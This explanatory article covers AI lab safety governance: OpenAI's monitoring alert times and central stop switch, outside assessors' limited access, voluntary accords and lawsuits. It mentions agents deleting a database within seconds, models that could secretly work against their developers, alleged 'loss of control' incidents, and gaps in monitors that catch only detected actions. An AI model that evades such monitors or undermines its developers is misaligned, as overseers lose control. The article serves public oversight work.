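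In July OpenAI had also moved its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Its chief research officer wanted safety staff to be involved earlier in decisions about models and launches. That aim is reasonable, but one person now has to weigh research progress against her own teams' objections. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, doubts that rules are enough. He blames a culture of rushing from one launch to the next and wants laboratories to have backup systems like those of nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

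### How quickly can a laboratory stop its own agents?

OpenAI has published enough figures to estimate its response time. In August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This is the right default because the activity stops when people are unsure.

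The company has since built a central stop switch called the Control Room. According to IT之家, it halts further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command. It acts on the shared system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch. An organisation with many bottom-up projects could do the same by routing all its agents through one service that the central team can shut off.

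The August targets and the time the switch takes add up to about an hour, nearly all of which passes before anyone gives the command. An hour is short for a training run that lasts weeks, but an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. Anthropic's program for evaluations avoids this delay by blocking a suspicious action before it runs, ending the task and alerting a person. It can block only actions it detects as suspicious, so the slower checks are still necessary. Monitoring also adds to the computing an activity uses, by about 20 per cent in OpenAI's estimate for its own system.

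### What can outside assessors see?

All these accounts come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

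| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Lasts four months; OpenAI chooses which staff the team may speak to |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
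| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual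 property reasons.

The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator might take trade secrets to a rival. This seems a good reason to control what evaluators publish, but a weaker reason to choose whom they may question, since staff often know about problems that nobody has written down.

The terms on publication have improved since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from the summary, and they had not verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made. Apollo, by contrast, can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely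 because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to vouch.

Access doesn't help assessors much if they lack the time to use it. METR staff and a colleague from another organisation had six days on site to investigate the most serious of the summer's incidents. Mother Jones reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

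None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. METR will see monitoring records for one run, and Transluce will see some safety case documents. Neither has the job of checking whether teams pause within 30 minutes, or whether every run that needed a review got one. For internal projects, compliance with these rules is probably the most useful thing an outsider could check, and checking it requires much less technical skill than studying a model's behaviour.

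Assessors also need employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of passing sensitive information to people including an outside review group without following company procedures. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, the researchers say they acted within their duties, and Altman denies that the company fires people for raising concerns. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Whatever their reason, the dismissals may make the remaining staff more cautious with the new assessors.

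### Which duties are binding?

OpenAI presents the four assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois has instead chosen to require audits by law. A company can't drop a legal duty when a competitor pulls ahead, though an auditor still needs a clear standard to check against.

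Existing laws have had less effect on internal projects than on released products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with a California law and the EU's AI Act, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. An experiment that never leaves the research department may therefore fall outside it.

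Courts may eventually reveal more than assessors can, because a court can order a company to produce internal records, while an assessor depends on what the company has agreed to share. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has not lost the case, and the number remains an allegation.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also intend to set up a joint industry standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI had proposed requiring companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. OpenAI complains that it has borne the burden of pausing without knowing whether its rivals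 apply comparable standards. Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, for reasons unrelated to any incident. Outsiders can't easily check the delay because the original schedule was never public.

OpenAI suggests basing the capability levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

Here N is the number of words in a test text (in practice, models predict fragments of words), and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. Lower values are better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of a quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a half has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step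 reasoning, so an agent could become much more capable without crossing the limit. OpenAI has published the values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
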